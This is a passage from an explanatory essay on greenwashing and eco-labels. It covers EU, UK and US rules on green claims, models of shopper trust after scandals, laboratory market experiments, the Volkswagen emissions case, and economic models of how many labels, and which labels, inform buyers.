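The directive also bans calling a product climate neutral based on offsets, whatever their quality. Firms may still advertise that they pay for climate projects, as long as they don't mislead anyone about what this means for the product. They may not claim credit for something the law requires of all products of that type, such as a spray can being free of CFCs, or make a claim about a whole product that is true only of its packaging. Promises about the future, such as neutrality by 2040, need a detailed public plan that an independent expert regularly checks.

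The "Planet Approved" leaf is now illegal too, because a sustainability label must come from a public authority or rest on a certification scheme. The scheme must have public terms and be open to any trader that can meet its requirements. The scheme owner must consult experts and other interested parties on those requirements, and must have procedures for suspending or withdrawing the label when a trader breaks them. A third party independent of both the trader and the scheme owner must monitor compliance.

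These conditions should remove the worst labels, but the directive still lets producers choose and pay the third party, the arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat. It also sets no minimum for how much a standard must achieve, so a well-run scheme with weak requirements can pass.

The law is also stricter about environmental claims than social ones. A coffee roaster can't put its own "fair farmer" logo on a bag, because the rule on labels covers social claims too. But the ban on generic claims covers only environmental ones, so if the roaster prints "ethically sourced" without a logo, an authority has to show that the words mislead.

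Violators of the EU law face fines of 4% of the related product's revenue in the country concerned, according to *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law* (Clancy, 2026). That may be less than they gain. If a green claim lets a firm charge 10% more without losing customers, the claim brings in about 9% of the firm's revenue from the product, so a 4% fine would not deter the firm even if it were certain to be caught. Clancy reports that firms could also have to pull the product from shops and run advertisements admitting to greenwashing, and these penalties may matter more.

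### The law that was meant to go with it

The directive now in force bans certain claims. The Commission had planned a second law, the Green Claims Directive, to set out how to prove the rest. Firms would have had to assess specific claims against scientific evidence, taking account of the product's whole life, and get an accredited verifier to approve them before use.

The European Commission proposed a law on green claims in March 2023, but it stalled in 2025 over worries about the cost to small businesses (Segal, 2026, *New EU Anti-Greenwashing Rules Enter into Force*). On 4 November 2026, the Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) proposed withdrawing draft laws that had failed to win enough support in the Parliament and the Council. Bonini (2026), in *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027*, counted 18 of them. The Austrian Federal Economic Chamber, WKÖ (2026),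 welcomed the news that the green claims proposal was definitely among them. The head of its retail section said in another WKÖ release (2026) that the proposal would have meant an enormous amount of extra work for Austrian retailers.

Gros (2026), in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing*, objects that European companies may not make unfounded claims but have no clear way to prove that a claim is true. Alfred Beerli, who runs the textile certifier OEKO-TEX, takes a more relaxed view. He told Clancy that if firms can prove a claim, they can make it. (His company sells that kind of proof.)

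Gros's objection is overstated for generic claims, because the directive names the schemes that count as proof, but it is much stronger for specific claims. An organic grower's fields may pollute less per hectare but more per tonne of food. The grower could print "less pollution" and show honest measurements, while a rival could cite the figures per tonne and call him a polluter. Proving the claim requires agreement on what to measure, which EU law does not provide for most products.

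McGuinn and colleagues found the same problem when they compared 31 claims with detailed EU rules for calculating a product's environmental footprint. In two clear cases, a claim that had satisfied the legal expert could still be misleading. An expert with a day to spend and no agreed method can miss problems that a careful calculation would reveal.

The new law may also change which true claims firms make. It makes vague claims risky but allows specific, accurate ones about a product's best feature, so some firms will probably replace "eco-friendly" with "bottle made from 100% recycled plastic" and say nothing about the contents. Others may decide that a green claim isn't worth the cost of legal advice and drop it, even if they could have proved it.

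### Britain and the United States

Britain relies on a general ban on misleading consumers and has no comparable list of banned green claims. Its competition authority, the CMA, has run a project on misleading environmental claims and published a code on how to avoid making them. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine firms up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court.

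The United States also has a general ban on deception. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the ban and explains in its Green Guides how it applies to green claims. The Guides are guidance rather than law, so the commission still has to show that a claim is deceptive. The table compares the 2012 edition of the Guides with the new EU rules.

| Claim | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
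| "Eco-friendly" with no basis | Banned | Deceptive |
| "Climate neutral" through offsets | Banned for products | Acceptable if sound evidence supports the offsets |
| True but trivial | Banned if the law requires the feature of all such products, otherwise judged case by case | Deceptive if it implies a significant benefit |
| Seller's own logo | Banned | Acceptable if the seller makes clear that the logo is its own and which proven benefits it stands for |

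The Guides give an example of a claim that is true but trivial. A manufacturer that raises the recycled content of its product from 2% to 3% can accurately advertise "50% more recycled content", but buyers will think the change is bigger than it is.

In 2022 Walmart agreed to pay $3 million and Kohl's $2.5 million after the US Federal Trade Commission accused them of selling rayon as bamboo. They had advertised some of it as eco-friendly, although turning bamboo into rayon involves toxic chemicals.

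In December 2025 Britain's Advertising Standards Authority, which the advertising industry funds to police itself, banned advertisements on Google in which Nike, Superdry and Lacoste used the vague word "sustainable" to describe clothes. It required evidence covering the clothes' whole life, from raw material to disposal, and none of the three companies had provided enough. The authority cannot impose fines, so the companies only had to stop running the advertisements.

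## What buyers do when trust is lost

A buyer can drink organic milk for ten years without learning how the farmer kept the cows, so her trust in the label depends on what other people tell her. In most years she hears nothing. When a newspaper reports a fraud, she gets more evidence in one morning than in the previous ten years, so trust in a credence attribute tends to change suddenly.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels. Of these, 900 are well policed, and 95% of the goods that carry them are genuine. The other 100 are badly policed, and only half of their goods are genuine. A buyer doesn't know which kind her label is, so her confidence that a given packet is genuine, *q*, starts at

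0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%

Each year a scandal hits 18 of the well-policed labels (2%) and 20 of the badly policed ones (20%). If one hits her label, she should think the label is slightly more likely than not to be badly policed, and *q*, the chance that a labelled bag is genuine, drops from 90.5% to about 71%. If she would pay 3 extra for a bag she knew to be genuine, the most she will now pay extra falls from 2.72 to 2.14. A year without a scandal would have raised *q* by less than one percentage point. Quiet years raise *q* a little more once she is suspicious, by about two points in the first year after the scandal, but it still takes 12 of them to bring *q* back to 90.5%.

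The example assumes that badly policed labels have more scandals. Well-policed labels could have more, because a scheme owner that looks hard for fraud will find more of it. If both kinds of label had scandals equally often, news of one should not change a shopper's trust. But a shopper can't tell from a headline whether the scheme's inspectors caught the fraud or missed it. If scheme owners expect shoppers to assume the worst, they have a reason to keep quiet about the cheats they catch.

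### Whom the buyer stops trusting

A shopper who reads that a dairy sold ordinary milk as organic might switch to another organic dairy, so honest dairies gain from the scandal. She might instead decide that the organic seal means nothing and go back to ordinary milk, which hurts every organic farmer. Or she might conclude that all labels are just marketing, and then Fairtrade coffee growers lose a customer because of the dairy's fraud.

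A shopper's choice probably depends on whether the news names a firm to avoid. Randy Constant's falsely labelled grain went into animal feed, so few shoppers could have known which meat to avoid. Even when the press names a firm, others under the same seal worry. In 2017 The Washington Post questioned whether milk from Aurora, a large producer, was really organic. Bawden (2017), a New York dairy farmer and head of an association of organic milk producers, replied in *NODPA Responds to Washington Post Article on Fake Organic Milk*. The campaign group that republished her reply said family farmers feared the affair would damage their milk's reputation too, though this was not a measured loss.

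### Laboratory markets where sellers can lie

In a laboratory, researchers know which claims are true. *Environmental Labeling and Incomplete Consumer Information in Laboratory Markets* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2002) describes an experimental market in which buyers earned more from high-quality goods but couldn't see the quality before buying. Letting sellers build a reputation or make unchecked claims sometimes increased the number of high-quality goods, but only certification by a third party, for a fee, did so reliably.

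This experiment often comes up in discussions of eco-labels, but its conditions were more favorable to reputation than those in a shop. Buyers learned at the end of each round what every seller had supplied, so quality was an experience attribute, as Cason and Gangadharan said in the 1999 version of the paper.

Fernandes and Valente (2018), in *Does a market with green goods voluntarily internalize externalities?*, kept the quality hidden until the whole experiment was over. They put 120 people at Royal Holloway, University of London, into groups of three sellers and three buyers, who traded for 20 rounds. A "green" good cost the seller 50 points to make and a "brown" one 40. Either was worth 100 points to the buyer, but each brown purchase took 10 points from each of the other two buyers. A buyer therefore had no selfish reason to prefer green, much like a coffee drinker who cares about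 the farmer. (The instructions called the goods only A and B.)

In some groups, sellers could call any product green. In others, they could also pay 2 points a round to certify a product that really was green. In the rest, everyone could see whether a product was green.

| Market | Purchases sold as green | Purchases that were green |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified claims only | 63.6% | 10.3% |
| Optional certification | 76.2% | 25.8% |
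| Quality visible to all | 18.1% | 18.1% |

When claims were unverified, only about one in six "green" purchases was genuine. In the first round 44% of sellers' offers really were green, and by the last round none were. Prices help explain the decline. Goods sold as green fetched 51 points on average, so a seller who really supplied green goods made 1 point on each, while a seller who lied made 11. A seller who openly offered brown goods got 46.2 points and made 6.2, which was still more than the profit on genuine green goods.

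Buyers could follow each seller from round to round, but a record of offering "green" goods did not help a seller in this market. It did help where certification was available or where everyone could see whether the goods really were green.

But buyers kept buying "green" goods. They never learned of the lies, and a green claim still made a sale more likely in the final analysis of all 20 rounds. They may have believed the claims or been happy to have an excuse. Either way, cheats continued to prosper and customers kept paying, as in the coffee example with trusting buyers.

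Certification more than doubled the share of genuinely green purchases, and certified goods sold at a premium. But dishonest sellers stayed in the market. Certified goods made up 24.2% of purchases, while another 52% were uncertified goods sold as green, and only about 3% of those were genuine. Nearly all the honest sellers had moved to certification, so an uncertified claim was even less reliable than before.

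These percentages could easily differ elsewhere, because only six groups traded in each of the first two markets, and 20 rounds among the same six people are not 20 independent tests. The results also depend heavily on wording. When Fernandes and Valente, in *When Is Green Too Rosy?*, described the goods in environmental terms instead of as A and B, the green share rose from 18.1% to 70%. The gap between the claims market and the certified one is better evidence than either figure alone, since both markets used the same neutral wording. But the certificate could not be wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how buyers react when a certifier fails.

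### Volkswagen and its neighbours

Regulators measure a new car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed driving routine. Volkswagen programmed some of its diesel cars to recognise that routine from clues such as speed, steering wheel position and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls in full during the test and turned them down on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency made the case public in September 2015 and said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

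Owners couldn't notice this by driving, so low emissions are a credence attribute. They are not a Potemkin attribute, because outsiders could detect the problem by measuring emissions outside the test laboratory, as researchers at West Virginia University had done with portable instruments on ordinary roads.

Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimated how the Volkswagen emissions scandal affected the other German carmakers. They combined a model of how buyers value cars with a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change in one group's sales with the change in another's over the same period. They estimated that the scandal lowered the value buyers placed on the other German firms' cars by $2,057 on average, and that this made those firms' annual sales 34.6% lower than they would otherwise have been.

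In an earlier version of the paper, Bachmann and colleagues estimated that BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart lost sales of about 105,000 vehicles in the United States, worth $5.2 billion. They found that damage to the shared reputation caused most of the loss and that a general move away from diesel cars added to it. Some buyers who gave up on Volkswagen chose another German car instead, which offset part of the loss.

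Buyers had reason to suspect other carmakers, because news about one firm can be evidence about others that face the same test and the same temptation to cheat. In 2020 the US Justice Department announced that Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz cars, would pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it too had cheated on diesel emissions. Daimler did not admit wrongdoing.

The result applies only partly to eco-labels. "German car" is a reputation rather than a certificate, and a driver who avoided BMW may have worried more about resale value than clean air. Also, if the scandal had made people distrust official emissions tests altogether, makers from every country would have suffered, and comparing German firms with others would not show that loss.

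In other scandals, shoppers switched to rival brands. *Consumers' Reactions to Negative Information on Product Quality* (2013), which used daily checkout data, found that they moved from implicated brands to uninvolved ones after a 2008 fraud involving leading Italian cheese firms. Law and Cornelsen (2022), in *Persistent consumer response to a nationwide food safety recall in urban India*, similarly found that after the 2015 recall of Maggi instant noodles, urban households bought fewer Maggi noodles for at least two years, and more of other brands. That was a safety scare, and people may react more strongly to a danger to themselves than to a false claim about farming. In both cases, though, shoppers knew which brand to avoid and could buy a similar product instead.

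### Bad news about organic milk

Kiesel (2012), in *A Definition at Last, But What Does it All Mean?*, matched newspaper articles about organic food to weekly milk sales in 181 Californian supermarkets in 2002. In weeks with coverage, organic milk sales rose by about 5% relative to conventional milk, and by nearly 11% when the national press wrote specifically about milk. The following week they dipped by almost as much, perhaps partly because people still had milk in the fridge. Narrowing the price gap between organic and conventional milk by 10 cents raised relative sales by about 8%, more than an ordinary week's coverage did.

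Critical articles had no detectable effect. The estimate was close to zero for the national press and a fall of about 5% for the local press. But the local data are consistent with anything from a fall of 11% to a rise of 3%, so critical local coverage might have done real damage that the study was too small to detect. The main analysis also stops before the national organic rules took effect that October, so it provides little evidence of how shoppers respond when someone breaks them.

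However, Gayle, Wang and Fang (2023), in *The Organic food price premium and its susceptibility to news media coverage*, found that negative stories about organic dairy reduced what American milk buyers would pay for the organic attribute by more than positive stories raised it. That is roughly what one would expect if buyers learn much more from a scandal than from years without one. The two studies measure different things, so both could be right. Some shoppers may keep buying organic milk after a bad story, but only at a smaller premium over conventional milk.

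Neither result measures how much a proven fraud reduces sales. A more direct test would compare organic sales in places where Constant's conviction was front-page news with those in similar places where hardly anyone heard about it.

### Does greenwashing ruin honest labels?

In the laboratory markets, false claims hurt honest sellers without a certificate, who had to compete with liars making the same claim. Certified goods still earned a premium, because buyers knew that the certificate was different. The results therefore only partly support the common argument that greenwashing destroys demand for honest labels because buyers who keep meeting false claims stop believing any of them. Shoppers may not know which labels are certified, especially when packets carry similar green leaves.

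There has been no general collapse in sales of certified goods. American organic sales were still growing faster than retail sales as a whole in 2025, years after the newspaper exposés and Constant's prison sentence. *Fraud in organic foods* (Ferreira, Tucker and colleagues) describes two decades in which the organic sector outgrew every other part of the American food market, and Constant was falsely selling grain as organic for much of that time. German spending on Fairtrade goods also rose in 2024.

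Sales can grow even when buyers have lost trust, because income and availability also affect them. *Income Shocks and Demand for Sustainable Products* (2025), which used data on food purchases from 2004 to 2019, found that households cut their organic spending when their income fell, and that high-income households cut it most. If rising incomes and wider availability would have raised sales by 12% in a year when a scandal reduced them by 5%, sales would still have grown by about 6%, and the loss would not be visible in the total.

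Another possible explanation is that most shoppers never hear about the scandals. In national surveys before the New England coffee trial, most Americans did not recognise the Fair Trade label, and people who don't know a label are unlikely to follow news about its inspectors. Suppose one buyer in ten hears of a fraud, and her *q* falls from 90.5% to 71%, as in the earlier example. Average confidence then falls by only about two percentage points, which would be very hard to detect in sales data. Kiesel's short-lived effects are consistent with this explanation, since even good news seems to have held people's attention for only about a week.

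Customers' inattention protects honest farmers from other people's scandals, but it also protects careless certifiers. Certifiers are strict because of *D*, the damage they would suffer if someone exposed a failure, and *D* is small if few customers hear about the failure or care. When customers do react, every farmer who uses a shared seal shares the loss, including those whose own certifier did the job properly.

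## How a multitude of labels confuses buyers

A shopper who loses faith in one label can easily find another. Ecolabel Index's *All ecolabels*, an online directory, listed 456 labels in August 2026, including one for clean beaches and one for makers of lead batteries. Big Room, the company that runs the directory, surveyed about 270 labels in late 2007 and had contact details for 340 two years later, according to *Global Ecolabel Monitor* (2010), which it produced with the World Resources Institute. *A Review of Eco-labels and their Economic Impact* (Yokessa and Marette, 2019) reports that the directory had 463 labels by 2018, so the total has hardly changed since.

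That may only mean that nobody updates the directory much. Its entry for Blue Flag, the beach seal, still gives the number of beaches from 2006. Some labels may already have been dormant in 2009, when the survey team could not reach 42% of the 340 labels.

*An Analysis of the Growth in Environmental Labelling and Information Schemes* (Gruère, 2015) gives a more systematic count of 544 schemes that started between 1970 and 2012. The number grew about sixfold from 1990 to 2010. *A characterisation of environmental labelling and information schemes*, an OECD report, finds that growth was fastest in the late 1990s and from 2007 to 2010, and may have slowed afterwards.

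Totals also depend on which labels are counted. The European Court of Auditors' *Food labelling in the EU* (2024) cites a 2013 study that found 901 voluntary labelling schemes for European farm products, and a 2024 study that found just over 200 sustainability labels on food. The European Commission counts 230 sustainability labels in the EU across all products, plus 100 for green energy.

In 2010 the directory had over 100 labels for food, over 40 for textiles and over 30 for forest products, but shoppers don't face them all at once. A coffee drinker, for example, would never see most of them. For many products, eco-labelled goods make up less than 5% of sales.

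Buyers often find it hard to tell who runs a label. Of the 363 labels then in the directory, non-governmental organisations ran 209, industry groups 59, governments 53 and for-profit firms 42, according to *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2010). But "non-governmental" can describe both an environmental group and a body with industry backing. Both can run timber labels, and their logos may look much alike.

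### What shoppers know about the labels they recognise

Many shoppers recognise a label without knowing what it requires. In a 1995 study described in *But What Does it Mean?* (Heyes, Kapur and colleagues, 2018), van Dam and Reuvekamp asked Dutch consumers to interpret labels they had recognised. The share with at least an adequate understanding ranged from 9% to 91%, depending on the label.

"Organic" is one of the best-known labels, but in a 2014 American survey 74% of respondents thought it meant that a product had no artificial ingredients, and 55% thought that organic meat came from animals that had spent time outdoors. Heyes and colleagues count both beliefs as wrong. (The second is partly right, since American organic rules require pasture for cattle.)

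Most of these figures are old, and newer ones are scarce. The European Court of Auditors found that neither the European Commission nor the authorities in Belgium, Italy and Lithuania regularly checked whether shoppers understood food labels. In the 2013 study, a third of consumers found the labels confusing and a third thought them misleading. People struggle even with information that the law requires on most packets: in a 2018 study for the Commission, fewer than half understood the difference between "use by" and "best before".

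Learning what a label requires takes some effort, and what a shopper learns about one product may not apply to the next. In 2010 about 89% of televisions qualified for the American Energy Star label but only 11% of light fittings did, so the logo singled out the best light fittings but excluded only the worst televisions. Shoppers can't always find out what a label requires, since 13% of the 113 labels that completed the 2009 survey did not publish their criteria.

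### Judging the product and the standard together

When a shopper sees an unfamiliar green seal on a bag of coffee, the coffee may be very good for the environment, or the seal may be very easy to get. She has to use the seal to judge both how good the coffee is for the environment and how strict the seal's requirements are.

Harbaugh and colleagues model this problem by giving a product's quality and a label's standard each a number from 0 to 1. A product qualifies for the label if its quality is at least as high as the standard. In their simplest example, every quality and every standard is equally likely, and neither depends on the other. The producer knows both numbers, but the buyer sees only whether the product has the label.

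Without a label, the buyer's best guess of the quality is 0.5. The *mean squared error* measures how far off her guesses are. It is the square of the gap between guess and truth, averaged over all possible products, and it equals 1/12 when she always guesses 0.5.

If the buyer knows the standard is 0.8, she can guess 0.9 for a product with the label and 0.4 for one without. If she knows it is 0.2, she can guess 0.6 and 0.1. Averaged over all possible standards, her error falls to 1/24, half of what it was without the label. If she doesn't know the standard, she has to make the same two guesses every time, 0.67 with the label and 0.33 without, and her error falls only to 1/18. The label then removes a third of her error instead of half, though the inspections are just as accurate.

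Seeing the label also lowers her estimate of the standard, from 0.5 to 0.33. More products can meet an easy standard than a hard one, so the label on this product is evidence that the standard is easy. Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke that he wouldn't want to join a club that would have him as a member.

The effect is strongest for producers with a bad reputation. The table shows the model's results for three firms. Low quality is more likely than high for the firm with the bad reputation, while high quality is more likely for the firm with the good one.

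| Firm's reputation | Expected quality before any label | With label, standard known to be 0.5 | With label, standard unknown | Buyer's new estimate of the unknown standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Middling | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Good | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

The label raises buyers' opinion of the firm with the bad reputation by 0.33 if they know the standard, but by only 0.17 if they don't, because they then take the label as evidence that the standard is easy. Uncertainty about the standard removes half the label's benefit for this firm, a third for the middling firm and a quarter for the good one.

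A label is most useful when buyers expect a product to be bad and it isn't. A careful farmer in a district notorious for heavy spraying therefore has the most to gain from one, but an unfamiliar seal does little to convince buyers that his crops are different.

### Adding more labels

Suppose there are *n* labels for the same attribute, each with its own standard, and the buyer can't tell the strict ones from the easy ones. Every product that qualifies for at least one label carries one. The buyer can then conclude from a label only that the product met the easiest of the *n* standards, even if it met the hardest.

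How much the labels tell her follows from the model's assumptions. A product of quality *q* misses all *n* standards with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Averaging over all qualities leaves one product in *n* + 1 without a label. The buyer's best guesses are

with a label: (*n* + 3) ÷ 2(*n* + 2)

without a label: 1 ÷ (*n* + 2)

and the labels reduce her mean squared error by

*n* ÷ 4(*n* + 2)²

The last column of the table gives this reduction as a share of the original error of 1/12.

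| Number of labels | Products with a label | Expected quality with a label | Expected quality without | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 67% | 0.63 | 0.25 | 38% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.58 | 0.17 | 33% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.54 | 0.08 | 21% |
| 30 | 97% | 0.52 | 0.03 | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.50 | 0.01 | 3% |

A second label helps the buyer slightly. Having a label becomes weaker evidence of quality, but a product that fails both standards is probably quite bad, and a third of products still do. Each label after the second reduces how much she learns. With 100 labels, a product without one is a very bad sign, but she almost never sees one, and she learns almost nothing from seeing a label because nearly every product has one.

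By this measure, four indistinguishable labels are as good as one, so a few extra seals on coffee needn't do much harm. A dozen or more labels for the same attribute do cause harm. The hundreds of labels listed in directories matter only if a shopper sees many of them on the same kind of product and can't tell them apart.

Producers may still have to pay for labels that don't inform buyers. Suppose there are 30 labels, a label costs 10 cents a bag, and the price of a bag rises by a cent for every 0.01 of expected quality. If buyers expect every decent coffee to have a label, a roaster who drops his label loses about 48 cents a bag, so he keeps paying for it. But labelled coffee sells for less than 2 cents a bag more than it would if nobody used labels, so almost every roaster is about 8 cents a bag worse off. Lizzeri's monopoly certifier also gets paid for passing nearly everyone, which leaves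 buyers just as uninformed.

A market where products go unlabelled can last just as well. If buyers don't expect labels, they think no worse of a packet without one, so a roaster won't spend 10 cents on labelling to gain less than 2. A shopper from elsewhere who sees only unlabelled packets can't tell whether the products failed certification or nobody applied. For years no major laundry detergent carried the EU's official eco-label, then known as the Flower. Manufacturers apparently just weren't using it, but shoppers could have concluded that the standard was extremely strict.

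### Borrowing and spoiling a reputation

Buyers might work out what a label means from the firms that use it, since a label chosen by a firm they admire probably has strict standards.

Suppose two labels, A and B, have unknown standards, and buyers assume that each firm displays the stricter of those it qualifies for. If a roaster whose quality they know to be 0.9 chooses label A, they should raise their estimate of A's standard from 0.50 to 0.57 and lower their estimate of B's to 0.42. A roaster that good can usually meet both standards, so buyers can infer that A is probably stricter. If the roaster's known quality is 0.3, the estimate for A falls to 0.16 and the estimate for B rises to 0.55, because A must be easy enough for that roaster to meet.

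Buyers now think better of label A because the admired roaster uses it, and worse of the label the poorly regarded roaster uses. A third roaster, unknown to buyers, therefore has a reason to use the admired roaster's label and avoid the other, even if it also qualifies for a stricter one. But when firms choose labels according to who else uses them, buyers can't tell from those choices which label is stricter. A firm with a bad reputation wants to share a label with a well-regarded firm, while the well-regarded firm wants to use a different one. Harbaugh and colleagues find that in general the firms can't all settle into displaying the strictest label they qualify for.

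This gives the owner of a new label a reason to recruit respected firms first. A 2002 EU report argued that the Flower would break through in laundry detergents only if one of the multinationals applied for it on its main products. A respected firm has less reason to go first because weaker rivals can then copy its choice, so the label's owner may have to offer it an incentive.

Harbaugh and colleagues did not test this theory on shoppers. The model assumes that buyers reason very carefully from who has which label, which someone choosing coffee in five seconds probably doesn't do. It also treats each product's quality as fixed, so it leaves out producers who improve their methods to earn a label.

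### Sellers who earn more when certificates are wrong

Shapiro and Vu (2025), in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers*, found that sellers can do better when certificates are less accurate. Producers may therefore not want clearer labels, even though confusion hurts the honest ones.

In a market game with 152 students in Vietnam, two sellers faced two buyers in each round. Each seller's product had a random quality that only that seller knew. In some sessions, sellers could pay for a certificate that always gave the true quality. In others, the certificate was right with a probability that varied from 50% to 90% between rounds, and otherwise gave a random number from the possible range. Everyone knew how reliable it was. Sellers then set their prices and decided whether to show the result. They could also make claims without a certificate.

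| Range of possible quality | Average seller profit, accurate certificates | Average seller profit, noisy certificates |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 | 42.61 | 44.83 |
| 80 to 100 | 45.82 | 64.06 |

The gain was small when products varied widely but about 40% when they were fairly similar. If two products both have a quality of 90 and accurate certificates show this, buyers will take the cheaper one, so the sellers keep undercutting each other. If noisy certificates instead show 97 and 84, buyers will pay more for the first. Buyers may also disagree about how far to trust a noisy certificate, which weakens price competition further. Prices were highest in the noisy sessions.

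Sellers also bought fewer noisy certificates than accurate ones, so they spent less on fees. Even before fees, sellers in the narrow range earned more with noisy certificates, though those in the wide range sometimes earned more with accurate ones. Sellers in the wide range earned the most in a third version of the game, which had no certificates.

Buyers earned less with noisy certificates than with accurate ones. In the narrow range, buyers and sellers together also earned less, so the buyers' loss was larger than any gain to sellers.

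The results don't apply directly to eco-labels. These certificates gave a number that might be wrong, whereas an eco-label can be accurate and still leave buyers unsure what it means. The buyers also learned the true quality after each round, which coffee drinkers never do. But sellers of similar products could still gain from unclear labels for much the same reason. Shoppers who can't tell that two coffees are equally good have less reason to choose the cheaper one. A firm that can't meet a strict standard also has an interest in keeping shoppers unsure which label is strict.

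### When more labels do help

People usually defend having many labels by pointing out that buyers want different things. One shopper cares about birds and another about wages, and a single label can't serve both. The calculation above doesn't contradict this, because it concerns rival labels for the same attribute.

More labels can help even for a single attribute if buyers know how strict each one is. In the same model, suppose each product carries the strictest label it qualifies for and buyers know every standard. Two labels then remove 70% of the buyer's error, and ten remove 96%, compared with 21% when she can't tell them apart. If the ten standards are ranked from easiest to hardest, a coffee that has met the seventh but not the eighth must lie between the two. (This takes the standards as given, though a lenient label may also draw producers away from a strict one.)

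Professional buyers come closest to knowing what each label requires. A supermarket's coffee buyer, who orders by the container, can spend a day reading the standards. Harbaugh and colleagues give this as the reason their model fits consumer products better than raw materials. Shoppers who trust the supermarket's choice benefit from that research without knowing what any of the labels mean.

Shoppers don't need to know the exact standards if they know which labels are stricter. Builders can earn silver or gold under LEED, an American label for green buildings, and most people know that gold is better. Only coffee that is already certified organic can carry the Bird Friendly seal, so anyone who knows this can tell that it is stricter than the organic seal. But only 17% of the schemes that completed the 2009 survey used grades, while 71% simply passed or failed a product.

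Making it easier for shoppers to learn what labels mean could increase total environmental damage. Heyes and colleagues find plausible cases of this in a model where buyers can spend effort to learn which of two labels is stricter. It can happen because firms change their prices when more buyers know what the labels mean. For example, the firm with the stricter label might raise its price, and some of its customers might then switch to a dirtier product.

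Another approach is to limit the number of labels. FoodNavigator's *Commission moves to block ‘proliferation’ of ecolabels from entering market* (2023) reported that the Commission's proposal on green claims would allow new private labels only if they were more ambitious than existing ones. The Commission now plans to withdraw the proposal.

Harbaugh and colleagues suggest promoting one label until buyers expect to see it on every product that qualifies. Rival labels can stay on the market, but shoppers will assume that a product with one of them instead couldn't get the main one. The main label doesn't have to be the strictest, and shoppers don't need to know its standard in advance, because they can judge it by how many products carry the label. If only two coffees on the shelf have it, it is probably hard to get.

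In many European countries, national or regional labels such as Germany's Blue Angel and the Nordic Swan had this position in 2010, and the EU's Flower was much less common. The Flower, now called the EU Ecolabel, had spread to 116,692 products by March 2026 (European Commission, 2026). That figure doesn't show whether shoppers have come to expect the label, or what they think when a detergent doesn't have it.

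## How a lenient label changes a strict one

Producers also choose between labels, and unlike shoppers, they know what each would cost them. *Label Battles* (Poret, 2016) describes the fear that "a bad label drives out a good one" because firms take the cheaper certificate until it becomes the norm. That could happen even if every shopper understood every label.

Fischer and Lyon (2014), in *Competing Environmental Labels*, built a model to find out when a second label does harm. In the model, an environmental group and an industry body each offer one label for the same attribute. Inspectors make no mistakes, and buyers know exactly what both labels require.

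### One label on its own

In the model, a standard *s* is the amount by which a firm must improve on ordinary practice, for example by polluting less. Buyers pay an extra *p*(*s*) for a product that meets it. They pay more for a stricter standard, but each further step adds less to the price. Improvement costs some firms more than others, and a firm with a cost of *t* per unit of improvement gains

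*p*(*s*) − *ts*

from the label. It joins if *t* is below *p*(*s*)/*s*. This cutoff falls as the standard rises, so a stricter label attracts fewer firms. Without a label no firm improves, because buyers couldn't tell.

The group wants the largest total improvement, and the industry body wants the largest total profit. In Fischer and Lyon's main example, *p*(*s*) is ln(1 + *s*), the natural logarithm, and firms' costs run evenly from 0.1 to 1.1. The share of firms that join is then the cutoff minus 0.1, so total improvement, averaged over all firms in the industry, is

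*s* × (*p*(*s*)/*s* − 0.1) = *p*(*s*) − 0.1*s*

As the standard rises, the first term grows at a rate of 1/(1 + *s*), while the second reduces the total at a rate of 0.1. The group therefore sets the standard at 9, where the two rates are equal. Only 15.6% of firms join, but each improves by 9, so the average improvement over all firms is 1.40. The formula for total improvement is also the formula for the lowest-cost firm's profit, so the group picks the standard that this firm would choose for itself.

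The industry body has to think about its other members. A slightly higher standard raises the price by the same amount for every firm with the label, but costs each firm its own *t*. Total profit grows until the rise in price only just covers the average cost of these firms, which is halfway between 0.1 and the cutoff:

1/(1 + *s*) = (0.1 + *p*(*s*)/*s*) ÷ 2

This holds at a standard of 2.16. The label then attracts 43.2% of firms, but average improvement is only 0.94.

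The group ignores what improvement costs the firms, which makes it stricter than the industry body. But when firms near the cutoff drop out, the group loses all their improvement, which makes it more lenient. The industry body loses little when those firms leave, because they make almost no profit from the label. Fischer and Lyon prove that the group still sets the stricter standard for a wide class of cost distributions, including even and bell-shaped ones. The result can fail if a few firms have low costs and a large cluster has much higher ones. The group may then lower its standard to keep the cluster, while the industry body serves only the low-cost firms.

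Real labels mostly fit the pattern. *The institutional design of ecolabels* (Darnall, Ji and Potoski, 2020) compared the rules of 189 labels and found that independent sponsors had the strongest rules and industry sponsors the weakest. Government labels were in between, closer to the industry ones. The comparison covers whether a label requires measures such as performance data, outside audits and corrective action, which is not quite the same as how much improvement it demands. It also relies partly on what the labels' own managers reported.

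### Both labels together

When both labels are available, a firm takes the strict one only if the extra price covers the extra cost. Call the strict standard *S* and the lenient one *L*. Firms choose the strict label if their cost is below

*a* = (*p*(*S*) − *p*(*L*)) ÷ (*S* − *L*)

and the lenient label if their cost is between *a* and

*b* = *p*(*L*) ÷ *L*

Firms with higher costs do not use a label. The table shows the outcome for the main example. The profits follow from the paper's formulas but do not appear in the paper. Both profits and total improvement are averages over all firms.

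| Labels on offer | Group's standard | Firms with it | Industry's standard | Firms with it | Total improvement | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's only | 9 | 15.6% | – | – | 1.40 | 0.11 |
| Industry's only | – | – | 2.16 | 43.2% | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Both | 9 | 8.4% | 1.53 | 42.3% | 1.40 | 0.22 |

(The paper's own table prints 1.629 for the industry's standard alongside the group's, but its text and equations give 1.529.)

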